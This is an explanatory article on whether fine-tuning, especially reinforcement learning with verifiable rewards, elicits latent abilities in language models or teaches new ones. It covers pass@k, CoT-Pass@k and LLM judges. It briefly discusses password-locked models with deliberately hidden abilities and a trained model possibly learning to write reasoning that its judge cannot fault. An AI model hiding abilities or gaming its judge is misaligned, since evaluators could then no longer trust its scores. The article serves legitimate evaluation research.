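# When tests disagree about whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it

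## Elicitation, new learning and the tests meant to separate them

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further, usually on a narrower task. If the model improves, the training may have drawn out an ability it already had or taught it a new one. Researchers have several tests for telling these apart, and the tests often disagree. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the open language model Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level mathematics and compared the trained model with the original. With one attempt at each problem in a held-out test set, the trained model solved 28.3% and the original 10.2%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 63.9% and the original 69.1%.

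*Elicitation* is training that makes a model reliably use an ability or knowledge it already had. *New learning* is training that gives a model an ability or knowledge it did not have. Both definitions compare the trained model with the base model, which here means the model just before the fine-tuning under study, whatever its earlier training. Papers use different terms for this distinction. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses "eliciting" and "teaching", while *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses "elicitation" and "creation".

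Elicitation may take very few examples, as Donoway and colleagues illustrate with the question "What is 2 + 2?" It has several true replies, including "4" and "A simple addition problem", so a model that can add may still give the wrong kind. One training example can be enough to show that model which kind the task calls for, whereas a model that cannot add needs enough examples to work out addition. The same task can therefore be elicitation for one base model and new learning for another. Donoway and colleagues report producing this switch by first teaching models a skill such as multiplication. A later task that depended on the skill then behaved like elicitation, and the information thresholds they measured in fine-tuning fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

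Knowing which training method was used is not enough to tell whether it elicited an ability or taught it. Researchers often describe supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, as imitation, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own answers, as discovery. Li and Liu object that example answers from a stronger model can carry abilities the base model lacked, while rewards can simply make an existing behaviour more frequent.

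The difference affects what model developers should do next. If an ability is latent, changing very little of the model can be enough to bring it out. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, in models that have billions, recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the ability is absent, a developer probably needs a source of new material, such as a stronger teacher, a search procedure or access to tools.

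The distinction also matters to people who check models for dangerous abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* points out that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do. Evaluators may therefore fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and see how well it then performs. A high score after such training is ambiguous. If the fine-tuning elicited the ability, the model had it all along, and Donoway and colleagues warn that people with limited resources might bring it out too. If the fine-tuning taught it, anyone else would have to supply the same information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that latent abilities have come to light in many models, sometimes long after release.

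Whether training elicits an ability or teaches it also matters when a model is better at a task than its supervisor. The supervisor cannot teach the task well, because its own answers contain mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that it may not have to, because a strong model may already represent the task well and need only a prompt to apply what it knows. This works only if the training elicits that existing ability. If the model instead learns the task from the supervisor's labels, it will learn the supervisor's errors too.

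Distinguishing latent abilities from absent ones requires special tests because the two often look the same before training. Donoway and colleagues point out that both can start from the same score and improve with more data.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The current model writes a group of solutions to each problem; Yue and colleagues used eight per problem when they compared algorithms. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program against a set of tests, and gives the solution a reward of 1 or 0.

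The next step compares each solution with the rest of its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm and the one behind the figures above, solution *i* receives an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make solutions above the group average more probable and those below it less probable, but it limits how much credit a single update can earn from any large change. Then the model writes new solutions and the cycle repeats. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution receives the same advantage. A bad step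 in a solution that reaches the right answer therefore gets as much credit as a good step.

When all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *NGRPO* (2025) notes that the same happens when all eight are right, because advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group.

How often every attempt in a group fails depends on how hard the problem is for the model. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* attempts fail with probability (1−p)^G. For a group of eight, that is about 85% when the success rate is 2% and more than 99.9% when it is one in ten thousand. *Don't Waste Mistakes* reports that, with 16 solutions per question, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) describes uninformative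 groups, whether all right or all wrong, as becoming more frequent as training goes on, because easy problems turn all right while hard ones stay all wrong.

So RLVR can directly reward only solutions that the model already produces at least now and then. This is the main mechanical reason to expect *reweighting*: raising the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. Li and Liu put the point in a formula for a common variant of the training, which adds a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the base model. The ideal result of that training gives a solution *y* to a problem *x* the probability

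q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). Take a problem that the base model solves 2% of the time and set β to 0.2. The multiplier is about 148, and the success rate climbs to about 75%. A large jump in a benchmark score can thus come from reweighting alone. A solution with probability zero, on the other hand, stays at zero whatever its reward.

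This does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so "zero" is not a usable boundary. Li and Liu instead ask what a model can produce within a stated budget of sampling or search, which they call its accessible support. Second, the formula treats each problem separately, but a real model uses one set of weights for all of them, so practice on problems it sometimes solves could change how it handles a problem on which it has never earned a reward. Whether and how far that happens is an empirical question.

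### Counting success over many attempts

The standard way to look for rare abilities is to let the model try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If a single attempt at one problem succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. They could draw *k* attempts and record whether any succeeded, but that gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger number of samples *n*, counted the correct ones *c*, and computed

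1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct one. Averaged over problems, this gives an unbiased estimate: it is right on average over repeated experiments. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for values of *k* up to 100.

Plugging the measured success rate into 1−(1−p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. Two samples will contain no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%, which is correct.

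Repeated sampling can greatly change how capable a model appears. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

The number of attempts allowed per problem can also reverse a comparison between two models. In a made-up test with two problems, the base model solves each on 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other.

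| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model's average reaches 50% after very few attempts and stays there, because it never solves the second problem. The base model starts far behind, but it has some chance on both problems and overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts. Both ends of the table are accurate. Someone who needs an answer on the first try is better off with the trained model, while someone with an easy way to check hundreds of answers is better off with the base model. In this example, training made one rare success reliable and eliminated the other, but it did not enable the model to solve any problem that the base model could not.

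### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, researchers fine-tune a stronger model, the student, on labels produced by a weaker one, the supervisor. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They first train a small model on correct labels and use it to label new examples. They then fine-tune the student on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tune another copy of the student's starting model on correct labels. This copy's accuracy, called the strong ceiling, is meant to represent everything the strong model knows about the task.

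The usual summary is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as if every label had been correct. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a model built on DINO, a vision system that had learned from images without labels. The supervisor classified 56.6% of test images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the same kind of student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5%.

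A student that beats its supervisor has not simply copied it, and Burns and colleagues interpret the extra performance as latent ability that shows despite the bad labels. The vision experiment fits that interpretation fairly well, because DINO had never seen a class label before the experiment and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on its frozen features. Results on language models varied with the task. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language benchmarks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

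### The diagnostics

A diagnostic is a test whose result researchers take as evidence for elicitation or for new learning. Six diagnostics come up often, and they measure quite different things.

*Coverage* is the share of problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples, or pass@k at a large *k*. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves the problems that the trained model solves, researchers usually conclude that training elicited the ability, as Yue and colleagues did from their results. Coverage that stays above the base model's even at large sample counts would point to new learning.

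To measure perplexity under the base model, researchers take a solution written by the trained model and calculate the probability that the base model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. For a solution of *T* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token)). It equals 2 if the base model gives every token a probability of one half, and it rises as the tokens become less probable. When the trained model's solutions have perplexities as low as those of the base model's own typical output, researchers usually infer that the base model could have written them, and so that training elicited them.

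A more direct approach is to test the trained model on tasks that the base model never solved in a large number of samples. Researchers usually take success as evidence of new learning. According to Li and Liu, a base model might never solve some tasks because the solution requires a series of improbable intermediate steps, and ordinary sampling seldom produces all of them.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, to see how its behaviour changes. If this makes the base model perform like the trained one with no change to its weights, the natural conclusion is that training elicited the ability, since the base model must already have had the machinery for the task. A failure to steer is harder to interpret, because steering can fail to bring out an ability the model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, whose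 models had abilities deliberately hidden behind a password, steering was ineffective at eliciting them, and fine-tuning worked best.

Linear probes also use a model's activations, but don't change them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, while keeping the model's weights fixed. If a probe on the base model predicts the right answers well, the information was present before fine-tuning, and researchers usually count a later improvement on the task as elicitation.

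Learning curves plot performance against the number of training examples or steps. A quick rise that soon levels off is usually taken as a sign of elicitation, and slow improvement that continues with more data as a sign of new learning. Donoway and colleagues have made this idea precise for supervised fine-tuning, though not yet for reinforcement learning. For every training example, they record the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average error on test data, and add up the differences. They call the total excess description length. It measures, in bits, how much generally useful information the model has absorbed. In elicitation, the amount per example falls steadily as the training set grows, because most of the information comes from the first examples. In teaching, the amount per example can rise at first, since a task may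 have several parts and an example of one part becomes more useful once the model has seen the others.

The contrast also appears within a single training run. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a language model as it learned to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue. Learning had stopped by the tenth pass through the data for terms on which the model had shown some latent knowledge beforehand, but the model was still learning the other terms at the twentieth.

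## Scoring answers or scoring reasoning after reinforcement learning on mathematics

DAPO-Qwen-32B is an open model made by training Qwen2.5-32B with RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Two research groups compared it with its base model on the same contest and reached opposite conclusions. Yue and colleagues counted correct answers and concluded that the base model could already solve what the trained model solved. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and concluded that the training had extended what the model could do.

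The contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. When Wen and colleagues scored answers alone, the base model overtook DAPO-Qwen-32B as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two groups disagree about how many of the base model's right answers rest on sound reasoning.

### Counting right answers

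DAPO-Qwen-32B is a small part of Yue and colleagues' evidence, and they tested it only on AIME 2024. Most of their mathematics results come from models that a separate project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had trained with GRPO on school-level and contest problems, rewarding only correct answers. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained version, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The researchers drew 128 samples per problem on the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME 2024.

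They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and with a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A model can never write a token outside that set, however many samples it gets, so coverage depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. A check at other temperatures suggested that the choice was fair. The base model did worse above 1.0, where its text became incoherent, and the trained model changed little.

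Trained models had higher pass@k scores than their base models at small *k*, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its SimpleRL-Zoo version at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

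The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is slightly stronger than its tables support. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, three of the resulting models matched or slightly beat the base model on held-out problems at *k* = 256, with the best scoring 69.7% against 69.1%. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six beat it, by at most 1.2 points. These gaps amount to a handful of problems either way. The tables do support the more modest claim that large gains at one attempt came with almost no gain at 256, and that coverage fell as GRPO training went on.

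The trained model may lose coverage because its answers are less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. That result fits the account of training in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), in which a rare correct approach disappears because training lowers its probability before the model samples it. The paper predicts that a higher temperature should not bring back an approach whose probability is already close to zero.

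Two models can solve the same problems in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of responses under the base model. They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version write 16 responses to each. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, in the same range as the base model's own likelier responses. Yue and colleagues infer that all the reasoning paths the trained model uses were already in the base model's output.

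Two problems and one pair of 7B models are thin support for a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity also averages over every token, so one decisive but improbable step may barely raise it. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives one crucial token a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the solution. Low perplexity is therefore good evidence that the trained model writes in the base model's style, but weaker evidence that the base model would have found the solution.

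### Distillation as a comparison

Coverage is a useful diagnostic only if some kind of training can raise it, so Yue and colleagues tested distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every *k*, while a version trained with reinforcement learning showed no such lasting lead. The researchers concluded that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

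A teacher model's solutions contain facts and techniques as well as a style of reasoning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. They sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 7,500 training problems and discarded the problems it never solved. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote solutions to the rest, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct solutions per problem. They expected the small model to learn the teacher's way of reasoning but no new knowledge, because it could already solve these problems.

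Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but coverage did not rise. The new model led at small *k*, and then the curves converged and crossed, much as they do after RLVR. By contrast, the publicly released DeepSeek distillation of the same base model reached 70.0% on AIME 2025 at *k* = 256, while the base model scored 56.7% at both *k* = 256 and *k* = 512.

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends coverage only when it supplies new knowledge. Their experiment makes it unlikely that a better reasoning style alone extends coverage, at least in models this small. But it does not isolate knowledge as the cause, because the two distilled models also had different teachers and different amounts of training data (at most 30,000 solutions for one and about 800,000 for the other). The gap on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30.

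### Counting the reasoning as well

Bad reasoning can produce a right answer, and this happens easily on the AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked these numbers at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Language models guess better than that, since they can usually narrow down the plausible answers.

Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@k, which uses the same estimator as ordinary pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought and the answer are right. The chain of thought (CoT) is the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer.

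A program can't check free-form reasoning the way it can check a number, so the researchers used a language model as the judge. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, read each problem and solution, listed any calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and omissions, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the reasoning. It judged every solution three times, and the researchers reported results under three rules: a solution passes if any of the three verdicts is yes, if most are, or if all are.

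With this scoring, the crossing disappeared on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their answers.

The judge rejected some of the base model's solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. One AIME 2024 problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B called the rhombus a square, put the crossing point away from the origin, and still gave the correct answer, 480. Another example, from the paper's first version (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a problem about a tetrahedron. The model set up some formulas, two of them wrong, wrote "after calculating the values" without calculating anything, and gave the correct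 answer, 104. The 2024 problems predate the model, so the correct answers may come from memory rather than luck, but either way the written reasoning did not produce them.

The other benchmarks did not show the same pattern. On MATH500 and AMC23 (problems from an easier contest), the base model found valid solutions given enough attempts, so the trained model gained little. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which has physics problems and free-form answers, and DAPO's training problems, which were purely mathematical with whole-number answers. That is plausible, but free-form answers are also harder to guess, so lucky guesses should inflate the base model's score least on Minerva, where reinforcement learning brought no gain.

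The gain also depends on the starting model. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. At large *k* they found no distinct gap between the two on either year's AIME, even when they scored the reasoning. They suspect that the model had already learned from distillation most of what it could learn from rewards for right answers.

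### A theorem about correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why RLVR improves reasoning even though it rewards only answers. For a given problem, let *v* be the probability that the model writes a valid chain of thought, *a* the probability that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and *b* the probability that a flawed chain does. Their main assumption is that valid reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does (*a* > *b*). They also assume that groups of solutions are large and contain both right and wrong answers.

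The average reward in a group is then

m = v·a + (1 − v)·b

Putting this average into GRPO's formula, with σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, gives the average advantage of each kind of chain:

valid chains: (1 − v)(a − b) / σ

flawed chains: −v(a − b) / σ

When valid chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones, the average advantage is positive for valid chains and negative for flawed ones, so training makes valid chains more common. If 10% of chains are valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 5% of the time, the average advantage is about +2.24 for valid chains and about −0.25 for flawed ones. But a flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer receives about +2.53, the same as a valid chain that does.

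The theorem concerns the probability of valid chains that the model already samples, so it does not show that the model learns anything new. Training can raise that probability a long way by reweighting alone. If *v* is 10%, Li and Liu's formula for ideal reweighting, with the same penalty strength of 0.2 as in the earlier example, gives a share of valid chains of about 64% after training, without adding any chain that the base model could not have written. The theorem is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

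The same formula also predicts that ideal reweighting will not change the share of right answers that have valid reasoning, which can be tested against the data. The reward depends only on the answer, so reweighting multiplies the probability of every right-answer solution by the same factor, whether or not its reasoning is valid. In the example, the valid share is two thirds both before and after training, even though accuracy rises from 13.5% to about 96%.

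In their own rerun of DAPO's training, Wen and colleagues found a rise in the share of right answers that the judge considered soundly reasoned, both on problems that the base model sometimes solved and on ones it had failed in 64 attempts. Problem-by-problem reweighting therefore cannot fully explain the rise. A likely reason is that all problems share one set of weights. Sound methods earn rewards on more problems than lucky guesses do, so training on the whole set can favour sound methods everywhere. This could still count as elicitation if the base model already used those methods occasionally. The measurement shows that reinforcement learning changed how the model reached its right answers as well as how often.

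The median share of valid reasoning chains levelled off at around 70% on training problems that the model had come to answer correctly almost every time. Once every answer in a group is right, training can no longer remove flawed chains.

The assumption behind the theorem can fail as well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model may hold mistaken beliefs that happen to lead to right answers, which training would then strengthen. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports something close to this on a set of automatically generated puzzles. On some tasks, such as manipulating a matrix, accuracy rose while the written reasoning shrank to vague or incomplete plans. As Wen and colleagues also state, the theorem doesn't cover problems outside the training set, so their AIME result rests on the measurements alone.

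### What each group's readers checked

Because guessing could inflate their scores, Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand. For problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts, they read every chain of reasoning that had led to a right answer and checked whether at least one was valid. On GSM8K, the base model had a valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally got right when it answered without reasoning, which cut the set from 30 to 18. The base model solved seven of the remaining problems on fewer than 5% of its attempts. They set one aside as ambiguous and found a valid chain for five of the other six. For the trained model, the figure was four of six.

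These findings look like a direct contradiction of Wen and colleagues, but the two checks barely overlap.

| | Yue and colleagues, GSM8K | Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Wen and colleagues, AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Base and RL-trained, size not named | Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version | Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B |
| Problems | Solved on under 5% of attempts | Same, after removing guessable problems | All |
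| Who judged | People | People | An 8B language model, with spot checks by people |
| Requirement | At least one valid chain per problem | At least one valid chain per problem | Every counted attempt needs a valid chain |

The AIME hand check did not cover the 32B models at the centre of the dispute, and the other hand check may not have either. The AIME check also left out the problems that are easiest to guess. This is sensible for testing whether the base model can reason, but it means the check cannot measure how much guessing inflates the full AIME score. The sample is also tiny, and five successes out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

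The groups also differed in what they accepted as valid. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution to an AIME 2024 problem about 900 residents and their possessions as an example of correct reasoning. After two abandoned attempts, the solution sets up the right equation. It then gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of two others as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A reader judging whether the model had the ability to solve the problem could reasonably accept this solution. Wen and colleagues instructed their judge to look for calculation errors and to approve only solutions free of errors in reasoning, so it should reject the solution if it detects the errors.

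An arithmetic slip matters little if the question is whether the base model knew a method. Training that removed such slips would raise CoT-Pass@k without teaching any new method. Part of the lasting gap on the AIME could therefore come from fewer slips, but the published scores do not show how large that part is.

### Judge errors over a thousand attempts

A language model that judges mathematics will sometimes accept a flawed solution, and large values of *k* magnify the problem, because a single mistaken yes is enough to count a problem as solved. Suppose that a model cannot reason its way through a problem but reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning on a fraction *g* of its attempts, and that the judge accepts a flawed chain with probability *f*. The model then wrongly gets credit for the problem with probability

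1 − (1 − g·f)^k

The table below takes *g* and *f* both to be 5% and assumes that the judge's three verdicts on a chain are independent.

| Rule for accepting a chain | Flawed chains accepted | False credit at k = 16 | False credit at k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 5% | 4% | 92% |
| Any of three | 14% | 11% | 99.9% |
| Most of three | 0.7% | 0.6% | 31% |
| All of three | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

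A judge that catches 95% of flawed chains is thus nearly useless at *k* = 1,024 if it votes once, but very reliable if a chain must pass three independent votes. Wen and colleagues make the more general point that when every vote must accept the chain, the false-acceptance rate falls exponentially with the number of votes.

But the votes are not independent, because the same model reads the same chain with the same instructions each time. If it misses a well-hidden mistake once, it will probably miss it again. If just 2% of flawed chains get past the judge every time, the strictest rule gives false credit about 64% of the time at *k* = 1,024. The protection from three votes depends on how often the judge makes the same mistake three times, and Wen and colleagues do not report its error rate on a large set of solutions marked by people.

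False acceptances may help the trained model more than the base model, even though the base model does more of the guessing, so they would not necessarily shrink the gap that Wen and colleagues found. The trained model reaches the right answer far more often, which gives it more chances to pair a right answer with a flawed chain. If it is right on half of its attempts and 30% of those chains are flawed, then 15% of its attempts are flawed chains with right answers. A base model that is right on only 5% of its attempts cannot produce that many. The trained model's flaws may also be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues raise the possibility that the model has learned to write chains in which this particular judge finds no error.

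False rejections would more clearly favour the trained model. On a hard problem, the base model may produce only one or two valid chains in 1,024 attempts, and if the judge rejects those, the model is scored as failing the problem. If each judgment independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a valid chain, the strictest rule rejects about half of all valid chains and the most lenient rejects fewer than 1%. This is a good reason to report results under all three rules, as Wen and colleagues did.

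Their spot checks addressed the same danger. They read cases in which the base model had a small positive pass@k but a CoT-Pass@k of zero, and they agreed with the judge that the errors were critical. This gives some assurance that the base model's zeros were correct. The published description of the checks does not include a similar audit of the chains that the judge accepted from DAPO-Qwen-32B, which would test whether those acceptances were also correct.

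Even with a perfect judge, 1,024 samples can miss an ability that the base model rarely shows. If the base model writes a valid solution to a problem once in 5,000 attempts, it has only about an 18% chance of writing one in 1,024, so its CoT-Pass@k on that problem would probably be zero. If the judge is sound, the AIME gap shows that DAPO's training extended the model's accessible support at a budget of 1,024 samples, but not that the base model had zero probability of producing the new solutions.

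### Evidence from training on the solutions

Wen and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO-Qwen-32B's solutions to its training problems. These copies nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on the AIME and did much better than copies trained on the base model's own solutions that reached the right answer. The researchers conclude that such reasoning chains "cannot be directly sampled from base LLMs".

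Kim and colleagues found the same with a 1.5B model. Training the base model on its own correct responses raised its test accuracy from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training it on correct responses from the RL-trained version raised it to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained version's 74.8%. They too infer that reinforcement learning produced responses absent from the base model's output.

These experiments establish that the two models' correct solutions differ in a way that matters for learning. They give less support to the claim that reasoning as good as the trained model's is absent from the base model. The base model's correct solutions include guesses and clumsy derivations. If only one in a hundred is as good as a typical solution from the trained model, a small random sample will contain few good ones, and training on it will help little. A sharper test would be to sample the base model very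 heavily, keep only its best solutions by some independent standard, and train on those. If the result still fell short, the case that reinforcement learning taught a new ability would be much stronger.

In these experiments, solutions from late in DAPO's training were better teaching material than early ones, even when the judge had marked them as flawed. The judge's yes-or-no verdict on the whole chain missed this improvement, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

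### Later tests of reasoning

Several later papers confirm the basic pattern in answer-only scores. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 120 AIME problems and 512 samples per problem. Reinforcement learning raised one model's single-attempt score from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at *k* = 256 the trained model and its base scored about the same, at 61.4% and 61.6%. A second pair of models behaved similarly.

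Researchers disagree about what such a tie shows. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, argue that when answers are numbers, pass@k at large *k* mostly reflects the number of tries. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) goes no higher than *k* = 32 for the same reason. Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure, Cover@τ, that credits a model with a problem only if it succeeds on a large enough share of its attempts. This excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes rare valid solutions, which are the evidence for a latent ability. A model that had only become more reliable would score higher on Cover@τ. The measure is useful for choosing a model but does little to separate elicitation from new learning.

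Few studies have checked reasoning directly at large *k*, and their results conflict. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) examined a random sample of outputs and found that most of the right answers came from valid reasoning, particularly at larger values of *k*. This supports Yue and colleagues' interpretation, but a random sample consists mainly of problems with many right answers, while the dispute is about problems with very few. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) supports the other side. It found a gap between automatic and human marking that persisted however many samples the models drew. On AIME problems, general-purpose models reached right answers through faulty reasoning more often than models specialised in mathematics did. If the same holds for a general base model and its mathematics-trained descendant, answer-only scores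 overstate the base model's ability relative to its descendant's.

The most detailed comparison of reasoning steps is in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), which compared 20 released RL-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. One test used physics problems that the starting model solved on one to four of eight attempts and that the trained model solved more often. A language model picked out the decisive step that separated the trained model's correct solution from the starting model's incorrect one, and a second reader searched for that step in the starting model's other attempts. The reader found all 26 decisive steps. The starting model had often written the step even in its failed solutions but had not carried it through.

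Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in the original eight attempts. Further sampling or closer reading ruled out most of them, and only five (3.5%) showed a real difference in physics between the models. Eight attempts alone are far too few to measure coverage, but the extra checks partly make up for this.

All 20 of Yang's main comparisons began with models that already produced long reasoning, most of them through distillation. For such models, Yang broadly agrees with Wen and colleagues that reinforcement learning made them more reliable at mathematics but added little that they could not already do. The disputed claim concerns models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which had no such preparation. The evidence that reinforcement learning extended the abilities of these models still comes from a single trained model, two years of AIME problems and one 8B judge.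 None of the later studies described here repeats that comparison at *k* = 1,024 with a different judge or with people marking a large sample from both models.

Even on tasks with stricter checks, the curves do not always cross after reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses are rare in programming, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues saw the usual crossing on programming problems, including for DeepCoder-14B, which started from a distilled model. Wen and colleagues tested two other models that started from a smaller distilled model in the same family, and both stayed ahead of it on programming problems up to *k* = 1,024. Guessing cannot easily explain this disagreement, so the training recipe and the size of the starting model are likelier causes.

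A later example is *AuXSpec* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a 27B model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of the test set, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve.

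## Questions gained and lost during training

A pass@k curve can stay level while the questions a model solves change. On a set of 50 language questions, a distilled 7B model and its RL-trained version, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, each solved 12, but only 10 were the same, so the model gained two questions and lost two during training. The gained questions are the natural place to look for new learning, but an average can hide them because the lost ones offset them.

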